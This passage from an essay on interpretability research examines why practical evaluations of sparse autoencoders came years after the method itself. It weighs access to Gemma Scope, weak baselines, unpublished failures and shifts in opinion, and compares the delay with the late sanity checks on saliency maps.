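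Work on SAE designs came before most of the practical tests, but the dates don't show that it displaced them. Researchers who enjoyed designing SAEs might not have run a careful test of steering even if reconstruction error had been harder to measure. Researchers also developed some better tests during this period, including Karvonen and colleagues' tests on board games.

Some researchers had argued openly against fixed measures of success. Potts describes an essay in which Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic say that interpretability researchers are still working out the field's goals and need room to explore without benchmarks. He has some sympathy with this view, but he thinks the lack of benchmarks makes new ideas harder to establish. A good benchmark score can win attention for an unknown group, but when there are no benchmarks, well-known groups get attention whatever they do.

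Potts compares the situation to linguistics, where he began his career. Noam Chomsky has always presented his 1995 Minimalist Program as a programme rather than a theory, and linguists joke that after 30 years it still hasn't graduated to one. Potts also says benchmarks need not be a burden, since his group made AxBench in a few months on a small budget.

### Access to good SAEs

Until Gemma Scope came out, few outsiders could test a large set of good SAEs on a capable model. Potts estimates that training the collection again would take 6.3 × 10²² operations, or about 175,000 hours on a chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Renting the chip for that long would cost $210,000 to $350,000. The estimate excludes running the Gemma models and storing their activations, and Potts says it may be too low because of the speed he assumed.

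Researchers without that kind of money could train a small SAE, as Huang and colleagues did, or use public ones for an old model, as Chaudhary and Geiger did with GPT-2 small. In both cases anyone could blame a poor result on the quality of the SAEs. That was harder to do with Gemma Scope, because its makers were among the leading SAE researchers.

For outside researchers, access is the explanation that best fits the dates. Farrell and colleagues published two months after the release, Wu and colleagues after five, and Kantamneni and colleagues after six, which is about how long one would expect a careful study to take.

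The wait for Gemma Scope doesn't explain why the companies took so long, since they had their own SAEs. Anthropic published its comparisons on steering and classification in October 2024, a year after Bricken and colleagues' paper and five months after the one on Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI described its SAE for GPT-4 in June 2024 and published its tests on moderation ten months later. DeepMind was using SAEs on GPT-2 XL by early 2024 but published its test on harmful intent in March 2025. These companies could have run large comparisons before Gemma Scope, but if they did, they didn't publish them.

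The burst of new designs also ended as Gemma Scope came out. Kantamneni and colleagues list only one later design, from December 2024. Researchers may have started testing because they finally had good SAEs, or because they had made the most obvious improvements and had time for other work. The two changes happened within a few weeks of each other, so we can't tell from the dates which explanation is right.

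### Single cases and weak baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues knew of three favourable results on practical tasks: Marks and colleagues' classifier, the work on regular expressions for Benchify, and Smith and Brinkmann's use of an SAE to find misaligned features in a reward model. Each study examined one example in detail, and their baselines varied in rigour.

Showing that a method helped once takes much less work than showing that it doesn't help in general, because one good case is enough. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets and tried ten settings for each of their five baseline methods. Someone who claims that SAEs don't help also has to answer the objection that a better SAE, another layer or a different task would have changed the result.

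Kantamneni and colleagues published preliminary results a few months before their paper, and the final results were substantially more negative. They report that some of their early conclusions favoured SAEs until they found proper baselines, both when they combined information from many tokens and when they looked for faults in datasets. They had wanted SAEs to win, so their only reason to strengthen the baselines was to get the answer right.

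Simple methods also did well on some tasks that had earlier counted as successes. Sam Marks later noted that deleting gendered words works well on the professor-and-nurse task. In Anthropic's hidden-objective game, searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline. Marks concluded that the tasks had been less impressive than they seemed, and that tasks on which interpretability beats simpler methods are rarer than he had thought.

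In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger said that people who steer models are often "not as eager" to run the strongest baselines, such as fine-tuning and prompting. Both methods were well known by May 2024, when Anthropic made Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, so a lack of access or ground truth can't explain why these baselines were skipped.

Weak baselines help explain why most of the encouraging results came before most of the discouraging ones. But the same order would appear if researchers had tried the most promising tasks first. RAVEL doesn't fit either explanation, since it compared seven methods and came out before almost all the other studies.

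### Flaws that seemed fixable

Many researchers expected to fix the known problems soon, so practical tests seemed premature. A 2023 SAE's failure at steering might not matter once a 2024 design had removed the cause. Smith and colleagues say the field's large investment made most sense while people hoped SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. Even in February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues were unsure whether SAEs were "just one result away" from being useful.

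This hope had some basis. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, returned to the sentences about Mary and John and found that TopK and Gated SAEs generally did better than other designs. TopK SAEs almost matched directions built from labels. This was only one narrow task, but earlier SAEs had struggled on it.

Some researchers held on to this expectation after the negative results. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga lists untried improvements, such as using earlier tokens to decide which latents to activate. agarriga thinks SAEs could work really well, although they hadn't helped with agarriga's own research. Because people could hold this expectation both before and after the tests, it can't by itself explain when the tests happened. It probably made testing seem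 less urgent while new designs were appearing every few weeks.

### Failures that nobody published

The published record would look much the same if several teams had tried SAEs on practical tasks in early 2024, failed, and moved on without publishing. Kantamneni and colleagues were surprised that there were so few negative results, but a timeline based on published work can't show how many failures went unpublished.

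The work that did appear suggests that negative results were not very hard to publish, though conferences may still prefer positive ones. Kantamneni and colleagues' paper appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. The DeepMind team released its results on harmful intent as an informal post because it didn't consider them a good fit for a paper. It had published earlier disappointing results on SAE training the same way.

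Teams can also lose confidence in SAEs without a failed test. According to agarriga, Lee Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs because of its theoretical views on how models represent concepts. The group began to decompose models' weights instead of their activations.

### When opinion changed

For about ten months from late May 2024, Potts writes, people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing. He met junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach. He says most negative evaluations had little influence until influential SAE researchers began to criticise the method, and that opinion then became much too negative. agarriga, who is far more hopeful about SAEs, also identifies DeepMind's announcement as the turning point and calls the reaction an overcorrection.

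Insiders had published unfavourable results before that. Arthur Conmy co-wrote both the unlearning study of October 2024 and DeepMind's post. Nanda co-wrote Makelov and colleagues' 2024 evaluation. He also said in the abstract of his talk *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), given at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, that he would assess how well SAEs worked and their biggest problems. None of this changed opinion suddenly.

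AxBench, Kantamneni and colleagues' study, and DeepMind's post all appeared between January and March 2025. Opinion may have shifted because three substantial results arrived close together, or because a decision by a team as prominent as DeepMind to change its plans had more effect than another paper would have. The dates are consistent with both explanations.

### Comparison with saliency maps

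Saliency maps, an earlier interpretability method, give some idea of whether this delay was unusual. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influence a neural network's answer, such as the pixels that led it to answer "dog". Karen Simonyan and colleagues introduced gradient-based maps for deep image classifiers in December 2013. A year later, a variant called guided backpropagation produced much sharper pictures, and both methods became popular.

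In October 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. Simple gradient maps passed the check, but the maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation, stayed largely the same. Such maps can't explain what a trained network has learned, because they look much the same for a network that has learned nothing.

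That check came 58 months after the first of these maps and 46 months after guided backpropagation. It was a random control rather than a practical task, so the fair comparison is with random controls for SAEs, which came sooner. Bricken and colleagues included one for their tiny model in the original paper. Heap and colleagues ran theirs on larger models 15 months after that paper, and Korznikov and colleagues published theirs, under a title that echoes Adebayo's, 28 months after it.

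One earlier case is a weak standard, though, and saliency maps may have gone unchecked for unusually long. SAE researchers also outnumbered the earlier saliency researchers, and they could learn from both the 2018 paper and *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which showed that a unit can seem to have one meaning in one collection of text and a different meaning in another. Casper criticised Anthropic for not citing the 2021 paper. He also listed calls going back to 2016, seven years before Bricken and colleagues' paper, for researchers to show that interpretability methods were useful in practice.
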